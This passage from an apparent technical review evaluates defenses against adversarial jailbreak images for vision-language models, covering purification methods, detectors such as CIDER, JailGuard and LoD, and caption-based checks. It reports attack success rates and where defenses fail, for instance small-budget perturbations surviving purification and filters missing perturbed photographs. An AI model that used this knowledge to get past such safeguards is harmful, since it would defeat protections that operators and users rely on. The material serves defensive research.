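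| Perplexity filter | Flagging pictures with low likelihood | Harmless pictures vary too much, and simple ones score high even if they are unfamiliar |
| Paraphrasing | Regenerating the picture | A paraphrase can drop a meaningless suffix, but a faithful new picture may keep the attack's visible patterns |
| Retokenization | Resizing or compression | Every letter of the text survives, while pixel detail is lost, and attackers can include the same processing in their search |

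A paraphraser can leave out a gibberish suffix because the suffix adds nothing to the meaning of the request, but a regenerated picture has to preserve textures, small print and faces, any of which the user may want to ask about. If an attack alters the picture heavily, the patterns it adds look like part of the content. Song and colleagues met a version of this problem when they used PixelCNN to repair pictures. Larger repairs could remove stronger attacks, but with too much freedom the method would turn every picture into the same image, the one most likely under the model.

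Retokenization weakened Vicuna's refusals. Resizing a picture again should disturb a vision-language model's ordinary behaviour less, because these models already receive most pictures in resized form. For the same reason, an attacker with a copy of the model will normally have optimized the picture with some resizing included.

Large changes do give a defender something to look for. The pictures that Qi and colleagues optimized with no limit on pixel changes started as random noise, and anyone reviewing uploads would probably notice them. Pure random noise also had a lower likelihood than any of the example photographs in Guth and colleagues' test, so an automatic filter might catch pictures that still resemble noise. A filter that forced attackers to stay within 16/255 would have some value. In Qi and colleagues' results, that limit reduces the success rate for disinformation from 91.1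 to 58.9 percent, not far above the 48.9 percent for an ordinary picture. For violence and crime, the restricted picture still worked 80 percent of the time, about as often as the unrestricted one.

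## How much of a jailbreak does image purification remove?

Image purification cleans every picture before the vision-language model receives it, so it doesn't need to tell jailbreak images from harmless ones. In a test on MiniGPT-4, it removed anywhere from a fifth to all of an attack's effect, depending on the image and the settings. Like paraphrasing, purification can at best restore the model's unattacked behaviour.

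### Adding noise and taking it away again

DiffPure, the standard method, dates from 2022. It uses a diffusion model, but instead of generating a picture from pure noise, it starts from a partly noisy one. DiffPure first mixes the uploaded picture $x_0$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

The number $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the step $t$ rises, so the image at a later step contains less of the original picture and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the vision-language model receives the result.

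A pixel attack depends on many small changes in one exact arrangement, and random noise of a similar size obscures them. Outlines and large areas of colour survive. The diffusion model fills in the missing detail with patterns typical of its training images, which are unlikely to recreate the attack.

The factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ is the noise level. At a level of 0.25, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.97, so most of it remains visible. At 0.75, the multiplier is only 0.66, and the noise outweighs the picture. Too little noise leaves the attack working, but too much destroys content that the diffusion model must then generate a replacement for, so small print may come back as meaningless shapes.

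### The test on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure on their own jailbreak images, using the open image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They paired each image with 1,225 text openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. An automatic classifier checked MiniGPT-4's outputs for six kinds of toxicity, and the table gives the share of outputs with at least one. The share was 34.8 percent with an ordinary picture.

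| Perturbation budget | Not purified | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No budget | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Purification worked best on the image with an unconstrained perturbation. All three noise levels reduced its toxicity rate to between 31 and 34 percent, slightly below the rate for an ordinary picture. The 16/255 image had raised the ordinary rate by 18.8 percentage points. Purification removed 16.1 of those points at a noise level of 0.5, but only 3.8 at 0.25 and 5.5 at 0.75. A second toxicity classifier gave lower figures with the same pattern.

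Qi and colleagues conclude that all three noise levels effectively purify the images, which overstates the result for the 16/255 image. They also warn that DiffPure can't fully remove the risk. An operator has to choose one level for all images without knowing what kind will arrive. The middle level looks safest here, since it left no image more than 2.7 points above the ordinary rate, but that choice relies on having seen the results.

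Light purification also removed most of the increase in identity attacks, the kind of toxicity in the search's target sentences, but not the accompanying increase in profanity. For the 16/255 image at a noise level of 0.25, the share of outputs attacking people's identity fell from 8.4 to 4.0 percent, close to the 2.7 percent for an ordinary picture. The share containing profanity stayed at about 37 percent, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary picture.

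### Why did the smallest change survive best?

The 16/255 image left the most toxicity at every noise level, although noise should disrupt a small change most easily. At 0.25 and 0.5, it exceeded the next-worst image by at most one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. It was clearly the worst only at 0.75, at 48.1 percent compared with 39.3 percent for the 64/255 image. Qi and colleagues don't explain this, so what follows is conjecture.

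Chance may account for much of it. Each budget seems to have been tested with only one optimized image, and DiffPure draws new random noise each time it runs. The published margins come from repeating the toxicity test, so they probably don't include variation from the choice of image or the noise. The 16/255 image also produced more toxicity at a noise level of 0.75 than at 0.5, and it is hard to see why more noise would restore an attack.

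The form of the attack may matter too. A search with a large budget can use strong, irregular patterns that don't resemble a photograph, and a diffusion model tends to replace these. A tight budget may limit the search to altering the photograph's own edges and textures, which a purifier is meant to preserve. But the 32/255 image started from the same panda photograph, and its rate fell to 36.1 percent at the highest noise level.

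At that level the diffusion model also generates much of the picture, so the toxicity might depend partly on what it happened to generate. The rate for an ordinary picture comes from one photograph, and some purified images scored several points below it. Purifying many attack images several times each, along with ordinary pictures for comparison, would help separate these explanations.

### Denoised images that still worked

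Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) had less success with denoising in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took five jailbreak images made with Qi and colleagues' method, paired each with 40 harmful requests, and denoised the images in up to 350 steps. As the denoising went on, the images' features became less similar to those of the requests, which suggests that it was removing harmful content. But a significant number of requests still got harmful answers with the denoised images.

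The same team built CIDER, a detector that refuses any request whose image it flags, and compared it with a version that answers using the denoised image instead. The second version hardly affected normal use but was a much weaker defense. Attacks that survive denoising may explain only part of the difference, because refusing also blocks harmful requests that the model would have answered with any image.

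These results don't necessarily contradict those on MiniGPT-4. Qi and colleagues counted toxic language in continuations of provocative text, while Xu and colleagues counted harmful answers to direct requests. A purified image might stop the model from swearing and still make it more likely to give dangerous instructions. The two teams also used different diffusion models, and the number of denoising steps can't be converted directly into a noise level in the table.

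### Blurring and compression

If a jailbreak image is as fragile as a GCG suffix, a much simpler disturbance might also break it. *UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares DiffPure with two filters that need little compute, using the open model LLaVA-1.5. One filter blurs the picture by averaging each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and the other compresses it heavily. The first two columns give the share of outputs that were toxic in some way under Qi and colleagues' attack combined with provocative text. The last column gives the accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

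| Defense | Toxic outputs, no budget | Toxic outputs, 64/255 | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| Blurring | 39.0% | 31.5% | 80.1% |
| Compression | 37.7% | 34.1% | 78.1% |
| DiffPure | 40.4% | 30.3% | 41.2% |

The filters that need little compute removed about as much toxicity as DiffPure and did far less damage to the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. DiffPure halved that accuracy, while blurring lowered it by two percentage points. The comparison has no figure for an unattacked picture, so we can't tell how much of the remaining toxicity came from the attack. Provocative text can produce toxic output with any picture, as it did on MiniGPT-4.

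Oh and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, which alters only the text. With the attack image that had no limit on pixel changes, 77.9 percent of outputs were still toxic, so the improvement depended on changing the picture. Their own defense, which adds one precomputed pattern to every picture and a fixed string to every prompt, lowered the rate to about 25 percent.

Compression did much worse in a captioning test. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 so that it would describe pictures wrongly, then scored its captions by their agreement with human-written captions. Clean pictures scored 115.5, and the attacks lowered the score to 4 or less. A filter based on JPEG compression restored it to 106.4 at an attack budget of 2/255 and to 77.2 at 4/255, but only to 5.0 at 16/255, where DiffPure still reached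 100.0.

Compression strength probably explains part of this contrast. Oh and colleagues used a very low quality setting that discards most fine detail, whereas the JPEG filter in the captioning test barely affected clean pictures. The attacks also had different aims. A caption can be wrong in many ways, so less of an attack's pattern may need to survive compression to spoil a caption than to get a harmful answer.

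Resizing, another defense that takes little compute, changes how the pixels line up with the patches that the vision encoder reads. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, tested random resizing and padding against attacks tailored to the defense. With this defense, LLaVA-1.5 scored 43 on questions about the attacked pictures, compared with 33 with JPEG compression and 76 on clean pictures without a defense. These attacks caused wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how well resizing would stop a jailbreak.

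### Adding noise until the features settle

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture. Fu and colleagues designed DiffCAP to choose the amount for each one. It adds a little noise, runs the picture through a vision encoder $\phi$ and compares the resulting features with those from the previous step. It stops when

$$\cos\big(\phi(x_{t+\Delta t}),\,\phi(x_t)\big) \ge \tau$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction. A diffusion model then removes the noise as in DiffPure. The idea is that a fragile attack makes the features change quickly as noise arrives, and that they settle once the attack has lost its hold.

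The team chose the threshold $\tau$ by adding noise to 100 clean pictures and to attacked copies of them. They stopped when the similarities between steps no longer distinguished the two groups, and set $\tau$ to the clean group's average similarity, 0.96. Different encoders and random samples gave nearly the same value.

In captioning tests, a fixed amount of noise was a poor compromise. With little noise, DiffPure scored 5 to 6 points below DiffCAP against small attacks and 18 points below it against a larger attack by an attacker who knew the defense. With its usual, heavier noise, DiffPure scored 11 to 12 points below DiffCAP in every case.

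#### The jailbreak result

Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack on MiniGPT-4, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The model gave prohibited answers to 16 of 40 harmful requests with a clean picture, 24 with the attacked picture and 14 after purification. Most of the change came from the 13 requests about violence and crime, where the number of prohibited answers rose from 6 to 12 and then fell to 5.

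This is the most direct evidence that purification can restore MiniGPT-4's normal behaviour on harmful requests. But the test is so small that, by a rough calculation, the purified picture could still have raised the rate by as much as 16 percentage points, compared with 20 for the attack itself. Fu and colleagues tested no other purifier on these requests, so the result doesn't show whether DiffCAP stops more jailbreaks than DiffPure.

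The stopping rule wasn't fully automatic either. For attacks larger than 4/255, the team set a minimum amount of noise, equivalent to a level of about 0.14 in DiffPure's formula, where the usual setting is about 0.25. An operator who doesn't know the size of an attack would have to apply the minimum to every picture and lose some of the benefit of adapting. Heavy, visible patterns might be a particular problem, because the picture's features could settle while the patterns are still there. This is a conjecture, since the jailbreak test covered only one attack size.

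#### What the proof covers

Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise will restore an image classifier's original answer. The noise, measured relative to the picture, must exceed

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When the classifier receives the clean picture with noise added, $p_1$ is the probability of the right category and $p_2$ is the probability of the most likely wrong one. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

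If an attack changes every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture by 16/255, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the formula requires noise about 19 times as large as the full range of pixel values, which would leave nothing to classify. The proof helps explain why noise weakens an attack, but it gives no guarantee against jailbreak images with changes this large.

### Two purifiers tested only on wrong answers

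F3, from Zhang and colleagues, counters the attack with a second, calculated perturbation instead of a diffusion model. It finds this perturbation using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They found that an attack changes the weights on the visual tokens. Adding random noise to the attacked image moves these weights part of the way back, though the answers stay wrong.

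F3 uses the noisy copy as a guide. If $x'$ is the attacked picture, $r$ the random noise and $A$ the attention on the visual tokens when the model starts its answer, the purified picture is

$$x^{p} = x' - \beta\, w \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} \lVert A(x') - A(x' + r)\rVert_2\big)$$

The gradient shows how to change each pixel to bring the two attention patterns closer together. The limit $\beta$ caps the change, and the weight $w$, which is between 0 and 1, varies it from pixel to pixel. The result looks noisier than the attacked picture, but the model answers more questions correctly. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations.

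On the open model InstructBLIP, an attack reduced the score on questions about pictures to 28.9. F3 raised it to 52.5 and DiffPure raised it to 61.6. With DiffPure, the whole process took 48 to 58 times as long as normal, depending on the graphics processor, compared with about four times as long with F3. On Qwen2.5-VL, the newest model tested, from 2025, an attack cut the score from 80.5 to 22.7, and F3 raised it to 47.6.

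Zhang and colleagues did not test F3 against jailbreaks. F3 is based on the assumption that an attack disrupts the model's attention to the image and that random noise partly reverses this. A jailbreak image may work differently, because it is meant to weaken the model's refusal rather than make the model misread the image.

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead trains its purifier on examples of attacks. It starts with a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, and trains it on pairs of attacked and clean pictures, along with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. The model learns to recover the clean picture from a noisy copy of it, using the attacked version as a guide. Unlike DiffPure's diffusion model, which has learned only what pictures usually look like, this one can also learn what attacks add to them. A second component, a fine-tuned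 Llama 2, adds a protective phrase to the user's question.

Zhu and colleagues report that the trained purifier reduced the attack success rate to zero, but so did DiffPure, and success here meant forcing a particular wrong caption. The two methods differed more in accuracy on questions about pictures. Against a kind of attack absent from the training data, the trained purifier raised the accuracy of the open model BLIP from 54 to 89 percent, while DiffPure raised it to 75 percent. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure did slightly better, with 77 percent against the trained purifier's 75.

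The team did not test the purifier with harmful requests. Training it on jailbreak images would be straightforward when the attacker has altered a photograph, since the original can serve as the clean image in the training pair. But some of Qi and colleagues' strongest jailbreak images began as random noise, so they have no clean original for the purifier to learn from.

### What purification costs

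Purification affects every user who uploads a picture, and pictures containing text suffer most. Fu and colleagues measured how well LLaVA-1.5 answered questions about clean pictures after each treatment:

| Defense | Everyday questions | Questions about text in the picture | Added time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 37.1% | – |
| JPEG-based filter | 68.8% | 34.6% | 0.01 s |
| DiffPure | 67.3% | 20.9% | 2.3 s |
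| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 28.3% | 1.1 s |

DiffPure reduced the score on everyday questions by about a tenth and the score on questions about text by more than two fifths. A diffusion model can repaint grass without changing any answer, but slightly altering a letter may change a word. DiffCAP lowered the scores less because it adds less noise, and the JPEG filter affected the two kinds of question about equally. Oh and colleagues found that DiffPure halved accuracy on ordinary questions, which suggests that the damage also depends heavily on the settings and the images.

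Purification may work even worse on charts and documents. Zhang and colleagues point out that a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture often distorts others, though their tests used mostly natural photographs. They also note that DiffPure produces pictures of a fixed size, while newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL accept many sizes. An operator would have to shrink a detailed scan before purifying it, and might lose the small print even before adding noise.

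If every prompt in the million-prompt service included an image, DiffPure would need about 27 days of computing on one graphics processor, DiffCAP about 13 days, and the JPEG filter less than three hours on an ordinary processor. For an individual user, the delay matters most when the answer is short. Zhang and colleagues' figure of about 50 times the normal running time comes from brief answers to simple questions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA took about six seconds to process an image and a request and write up to 300 tokens, so DiffPure's 2.3 seconds would add roughly a third.

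CoDefend damages clean pictures less than DiffPure does, reducing the similarity between captions and pictures by 4 to 6 percent, compared with 10 to 16 percent for DiffPure. But it runs a diffusion model on every picture, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this causes a noticeable delay.

All these drawbacks affect a service's operator and users. Like any filter, purification does not stop attackers who run an open model themselves.

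## How do detectors try to recognise a jailbreak image?

Likelihood varies too much among harmless images to distinguish attacks, so researchers have looked for other signs. Some detectors alter the image and measure what changes, some compare different parts of it, and some examine the protected model's internal activity. Each method works only if the sign it looks for is present in attacks and absent from ordinary images.

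### Change under denoising

CIDER, the detector that Xu and colleagues built, relies on the idea that a jailbreak image carries some of the harmful request in its pixels. To test this, the team used the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 to turn pictures and requests into vectors, and measured how similar the pictures were to the requests. A jailbreak image was almost always more similar to a given harmful request than an ordinary photograph was. But the similarities varied so much from one request to the next that no single cutoff separated the two kinds of picture.

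CIDER therefore compares each picture with denoised copies of itself. If $E_{\text{text}}$, $E_{o}$ and $E_{d}$ are the vectors for the text, the original picture and a denoised copy, it flags the picture when

$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{o}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{d}) > \tau$$

for any copy. It checks a copy after every 50 of its 350 denoising steps. Denoising makes a jailbreak image less similar to the request, while an ordinary picture should change little. If no copy crosses the threshold, the model receives the original picture, so the denoising never blurs what it sees.

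Xu and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95 percent of clean images would pass when paired with harmful requests. CIDER detected 79.7 percent of 800 attacks that paired harmful requests with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak images, and 93.9 percent of attacks made with another pixel-optimization method. It added about one second per request.

With CIDER, the attack success rate fell from 60 to 0 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 57 to 9 percent on MiniGPT-4. The zero is surprising because CIDER missed a fifth of the attacks. If those misses had been a random sample, about 12 percent of all attempts would still have worked on LLaVA. The missed attacks must therefore have been ones that failed on LLaVA anyway, perhaps because CIDER uses LLaVA's own encoders. The 9 percent on MiniGPT-4 is close to what random misses would leave.

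Models protected by CIDER scored about 30 percent lower on MM-Vet, a test of general questions about pictures. CIDER can lower a score only by refusing, so it must have blocked nearly a third of the answers that would have earned credit, although its threshold was meant to stop only 5 percent of clean images. If every prompt in the million-prompt service included a picture, that would mean roughly 300,000 wrongful refusals instead of 50,000.

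Xu and colleagues blame the policy of refusing outright and suggest several thresholds with milder responses. The way they set the threshold may also be at fault. A photograph of a dog has little in common with a harmful request, so denoising can't make the two much less similar. But a real user is more likely to ask about the dog, so the picture starts out similar to the question, and denoising may blur the dog and lower the similarity as it would for an attack. The losses on MM-Vet fit this explanation fairly well, since they were largest for recognition, knowledge and language generation and small for reading text, spatial questions and mathematics.

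A later test had a similar result. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared CIDER with their own detector, using ordinary questions about pictures as the harmless inputs. On two of three models, CIDER usually rated an input with one of Qi and colleagues' jailbreak images as less suspicious than a harmless input.

### Answers that change when the input does

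*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) exploits the same fragility as SmoothLLM, but in pictures as well as text. It makes eight altered copies of the input and has the protected model answer each one. It alters text by inserting punctuation or mask symbols, or by translating the prompt into another language and back. It alters pictures by rotating them, blurring them or reducing the number of colour levels.

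JailGuard then measures how much the answers disagree. It converts each answer to a vector and calculates the cosine similarity $S_{ik}$ between every pair of answers $i$ and $k$. Dividing answer $i$'s similarities by their total gives a set of shares that add up to 1:

$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_{m} S_{im}}$$

Two answers with the same meaning have nearly the same shares. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, expresses how far apart they are:

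$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

JailGuard flags an input if any pair of answers has a divergence of at least 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images. Suppose seven of the eight answers are identical and the eighth is a refusal with a similarity of 0.5 to the others. The largest divergence is then about 0.13, well above either threshold. If the eighth answer is only worded differently and has a similarity of 0.8, the largest divergence is about 0.01 and the input passes. A separate rule flags inputs for which all eight answers are refusals, since these would agree with one another and the divergence test would miss them.

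One odd answer can therefore be enough for JailGuard to flag an input, whereas SmoothLLM works only if the attack fails on at least half of the copies. This makes JailGuard better at catching attacks that survive most edits, but more likely to flag a harmless question that gets one unusual answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the picture version of JailGuard on 600 harmless inputs and 400 attacks that had worked on MiniGPT-4. Half of the attacks used optimized pixels, and half displayed harmful words in the picture. JailGuard detected 88 percent of the attacks, and its published precision implies that it flagged about 21 percent of the harmless inputs. On text, it detected 86 percent of attacks and flagged 14 percent of harmless prompts. The team traced some false alarms to open-ended requests, such as one for chat group names, which get different answers each time even when unaltered.

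Making more copies does not solve this. In a smaller test, going from 2 to 32 copies raised the detection rate for pictures from 60 to 100 percent, but it also gave harmless inputs more chances to get an unusual answer. For most kinds of alteration, overall accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies.

JailGuard also depends on the protected model's safety training. Breaking an attack changes the answer only if the model then refuses, and a model that rarely refuses may give a harmful answer to all eight copies. Xu and colleagues found a wide range when they compared the two detectors:

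| Detector and protected model | Attacks detected | Time per request, compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, InstructBLIP | 32% | 8.8 times |
| JailGuard, LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 8.3 times |
| JailGuard, MiniGPT-4 | 70% | 8.5 times |
| JailGuard, Qwen-VL | 78% | 8.1 times |
| JailGuard, GPT-4V | 94% | 8.1 times |
| CIDER, any of these models | 80% | 1.0 to 1.2 times |

CIDER does not use the protected model's answers, so its detection rate is the same for every model. The time difference could be smaller in practice, because an operator can process all eight copies in one batch. The JailGuard paper estimates that this would take one or two seconds and about 25 percent more memory on MiniGPT-4, though the model would still have to generate eight answers.

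JailGuard's performance also depends on the harmless inputs used to test it. In Liang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.6 with Qi and colleagues' attack, its AUROC was 0.72 when the harmless questions came from SEED-Bench, but 0.49, no better than guessing, when they came from MM-Vet2. MM-Vet2 questions require free-form answers, which can vary much more than SEED-Bench's multiple-choice answers even when the question is harmless.

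### Uneven pixels

Some attacks paste text or an extra picture into an image, and the added part may look statistically different from the rest. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, built a detector for this that needs neither a language model nor a vision encoder. It divides the picture into two regions and calculates the entropy of each:

$$E(R) = -\sum_{x=0}^{255} P_R(x)\,\log_2 P_R(x)$$

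Here $P_R(x)$ is the share of pixels in region $R$ with brightness $x$. With the logarithm to base 2, a plain white region has an entropy of 0, and a region that uses all 256 levels equally often has an entropy of 8. The detector repeats the calculation for different ways of dividing the picture in two and keeps the largest difference in entropy between the two regions. A simple classifier then uses that difference to label the picture as an attack or an ordinary photograph.

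Trying several divisions helps because one dividing line may split the added material evenly and hide it. Kao and colleagues derive the number of random divisions that should be enough if an attack alters at least a share $\alpha$ of the picture and the operator accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing it:

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

The formula gives 30 divisions for a 5 percent chance of missing an attack that covers a tenth of the picture. In practice, the team used a faster method that rotates the dividing line.

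The detector resembles windowed perplexity because it compares parts of the input instead of averaging over the whole. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the order of the tokens, this entropy depends only on how often each brightness occurs, so shuffling the pixels within a region would leave the score unchanged.

The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 across subjects on HADES, an attack that combines optimized pictures with displayed text. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 on pictures from MM-SafetyBench, many of which also contain words, and was close to 0.5 on an attack that Kao and colleagues designed to blend the text into a generated scene.

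The team didn't report detection rates for jailbreak images made only by small pixel changes, and the method seems poorly suited to detecting them. An attack with a budget of 16/255 usually alters the whole picture, so it should affect both regions in much the same way and leave the difference between them almost unchanged.

The method may also raise false alarms. The harmless examples were 150 photographs from ImageNet, and Kao and colleagues limited the method to pictures without common kinds of noise. Slides, web pages and photographs with captions often put a plain area next to a detailed one, which produces a large entropy difference.

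### Internal activations

A jailbreak changes the model's final answer, but it may not remove every sign of the harmful request from the calculations behind it. Liang and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Learning to Detect (LoD). A vision-language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. At each layer, LoD uses a linear probe, like the one in the first stage of Anthropic's classifiers, to convert the last input token's list into a probability that the request is unsafe. The team trained one probe per layer on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, each with a matching generated picture and none with a jailbreak attack. LoD keeps the probes that are at least 90 percent accurate, and their outputs form a profile of probabilities across the layers.

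On average, the profiles of attacked requests fell between those of harmless and plainly harmful requests, so the attacks only partly hid the harm from the probes. Liang and colleagues explain that these attacks mainly optimize the model's output, so traces of the harmful request can remain in the layers before the output.

To turn a profile $S$ into a score, LoD uses an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The team trained it only on harmless profiles, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

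$$\delta = \lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the reconstructed profile. Because the training includes no attacks, LoD doesn't depend on recognising one known method.

The team compared LoD with five other detectors. MirrorCheck has the model caption the picture, generates a new picture from the caption and compares the two. GradSafe analyses the gradients that an input produces in safety-related parts of the model, and HiddenDetect compares the model's internal activity with words typical of refusals. The table gives the AUROC for Qi and colleagues' attack, with SEED-Bench questions as the harmless inputs. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of attacks caught on the three models when each detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless inputs.

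| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.3–8% |
| CIDER | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0–4% |
| JailGuard | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2–44% |
| GradSafe | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 38–92% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 15–80% |
| LoD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The three detectors that use the model's internal calculations did better overall, but two of them varied greatly between models. LoD's results were nearly perfect on four other attacks too. LoD took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds per input, compared with 15 to 21 seconds for JailGuard.

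LoD's average AUROC over the five attacks was between 0.97 and 0.98 when the harmless inputs were the more varied MM-Vet2 questions. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper, reports similar averages for six attacks. Its lowest single result was 0.88, on CogVLM, for an attack that hides the request by encrypting it across text and image. The AUROC for Qi and colleagues' attack stayed above 0.99 on all three models.

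#### What might the probes be recognising?

The attacked inputs in these tests contained harmful requests, while the harmless inputs were general questions about pictures. LoD could therefore score well by recognising a harmful subject, even if it did not respond to the altered pixels. This is likely, because its probes were trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator may not mind, because the purpose is to stop harmful answers. But the results would then be weaker evidence of how LoD handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as medicines or computer security, which neither set of harmless questions was designed to cover. Pairing jailbreak images with harmless questions would help to show whether LoD responds to the picture itself.

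Setting a threshold is also harder than one would expect from the AUROC figures. Liang and colleagues chose thresholds that would let 90 percent of about 200 harmless samples pass. The threshold for LLaVA-1.6 was 0.075, but harmless questions from MM-Vet2 scored 0.107 on average. The average harmless score also exceeded the threshold for the other two models. A rough calculation from the published averages and maximums gives a false-alarm rate of at least 5 to 8 percent on these questions, and the true rate is probably much higher. A higher threshold would help, since Qi and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA-1.6 all scored at least 0.37, but some harmless questions scored up to 0.75.

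LoD needs access to the numbers inside the model. Companies that run their own models and anyone using an open model have this access, but customers who reach a commercial model over the internet usually don't. The probes also have to be refitted for each model, which takes only seconds. Liang and colleagues warn, however, that a major change in a model's design or safety training might require changes to the detector.

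#### Similar detectors from 2026

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares internal activity for jailbreak and ordinary prompts in eight language models, including one with a different architecture from most chatbots, and reports similar patterns across them. Its evidence comes only from text, so it supports the general idea of detecting jailbreaks from internal activity more than the use of that idea on images.

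*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector for language models that also works on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat. The detector tracks how an input's representation changes inside the model and compares this with 300 harmless and 300 harmful examples. The attack images used to test it include displayed text, generated scenes and mixtures of the two. Good results on these images don't show that it would recognise a photograph with small optimized changes.

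### Why a filter for violent pictures can miss the attack

Many services already screen uploads for violent or sexually explicit pictures. These filters classify what a picture shows, but a jailbreak image need not show anything objectionable. One of Qi and colleagues' images was a photograph of a panda with small pixel changes. A filter could correctly classify its content as harmless, because the harm comes from the picture's effect on the model's answer.

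Lowering the filter's threshold would not help much either. The filter would flag more pictures of wounds, weapons or bare skin, but the panda resembles none of these. Even a jailbreak image that started as random noise may pass, since noise doesn't belong to any prohibited category.

Content filters are more useful against attacks that rely on visible material. A moderation filter may recognise a scene that illustrates the harmful request. If the picture displays the request in words, software can extract them and pass them to a text filter. Xu and colleagues recommend this for displayed text but note that it fails against optimized pixels, which contain no words to extract.

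Text filters that check the prompt and the answer catch some of what an image filter misses, but not all. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined an optimized image with text designed to get past these text filters, and succeeded in 52.8 percent of attempts on commercial vision-language models. This result concerns text filters and doesn't measure how well image filters work.

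### Checks that use a caption

Captioning a picture replaces it with text, which can't directly carry an optimized pixel pattern. A model's safety training may also work better on text. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), a defense from 2024, uses captions for this purpose. The model first answers the request normally and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it. Otherwise, the model describes the picture in text and answers again using the description instead of the picture, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

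This procedure depends on the model recognising its own harmful answer. When the JailGuard team tested the self-judging step as a detector on their picture attacks, it found only 34 percent of them and, judging by its precision, flagged about 5 percent of the harmless inputs. The caption could also be a weak point, because the model writes it from the attacked picture, and pixel attacks can make captions wrong.

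*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that a caption-based check can improve safety without recognising anything in the picture. The team disguised harmful requests as computer code or formal logic and sent each one to five commercial models, either alone or with an unrelated picture. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, requests disguised as code and sent alone succeeded 83 percent of the time, both without a defense and with ECSO, a caption-based check. When the team attached the unrelated picture, ECSO cut the rate to 10 percent.

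Without ECSO, the picture had little effect, with changes in success rates ranging from a 9-point fall to a 1-point rise. With ECSO, it lowered success rates by at least 20 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and disguise. A blank white image worked about as well as a photograph, so the picture's content can't explain the result. The effect also appeared on three open models that the team ran without outside moderation, although it was much weaker on one of them.

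Zhang and colleagues suggest that any image triggers ECSO's second check, whatever it shows. They present this as a hypothesis because they could not inspect the commercial systems. The instruction to answer harmlessly may also contribute, since it applies even when the caption describes a blank page. Either way, a fall in attack success under a caption-based check doesn't prove that the check recognised a jailbreak image. The study didn't include pixel-optimized images, so it doesn't show how well ECSO handles them.

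Adding a picture to every request to trigger the check also made models refuse more harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts, it raised the refusal rate without ECSO from 3–22 percent to 20–79 percent, depending on the model. The team therefore tried adding a picture only when a small language model classified the request as disguised. Refusals of harmless prompts returned to about their usual level. The protection remained for requests disguised as code, nearly all of which the small model detected, but mostly disappeared for those written in formal logic, of which it detected only 12 to 16 percent.

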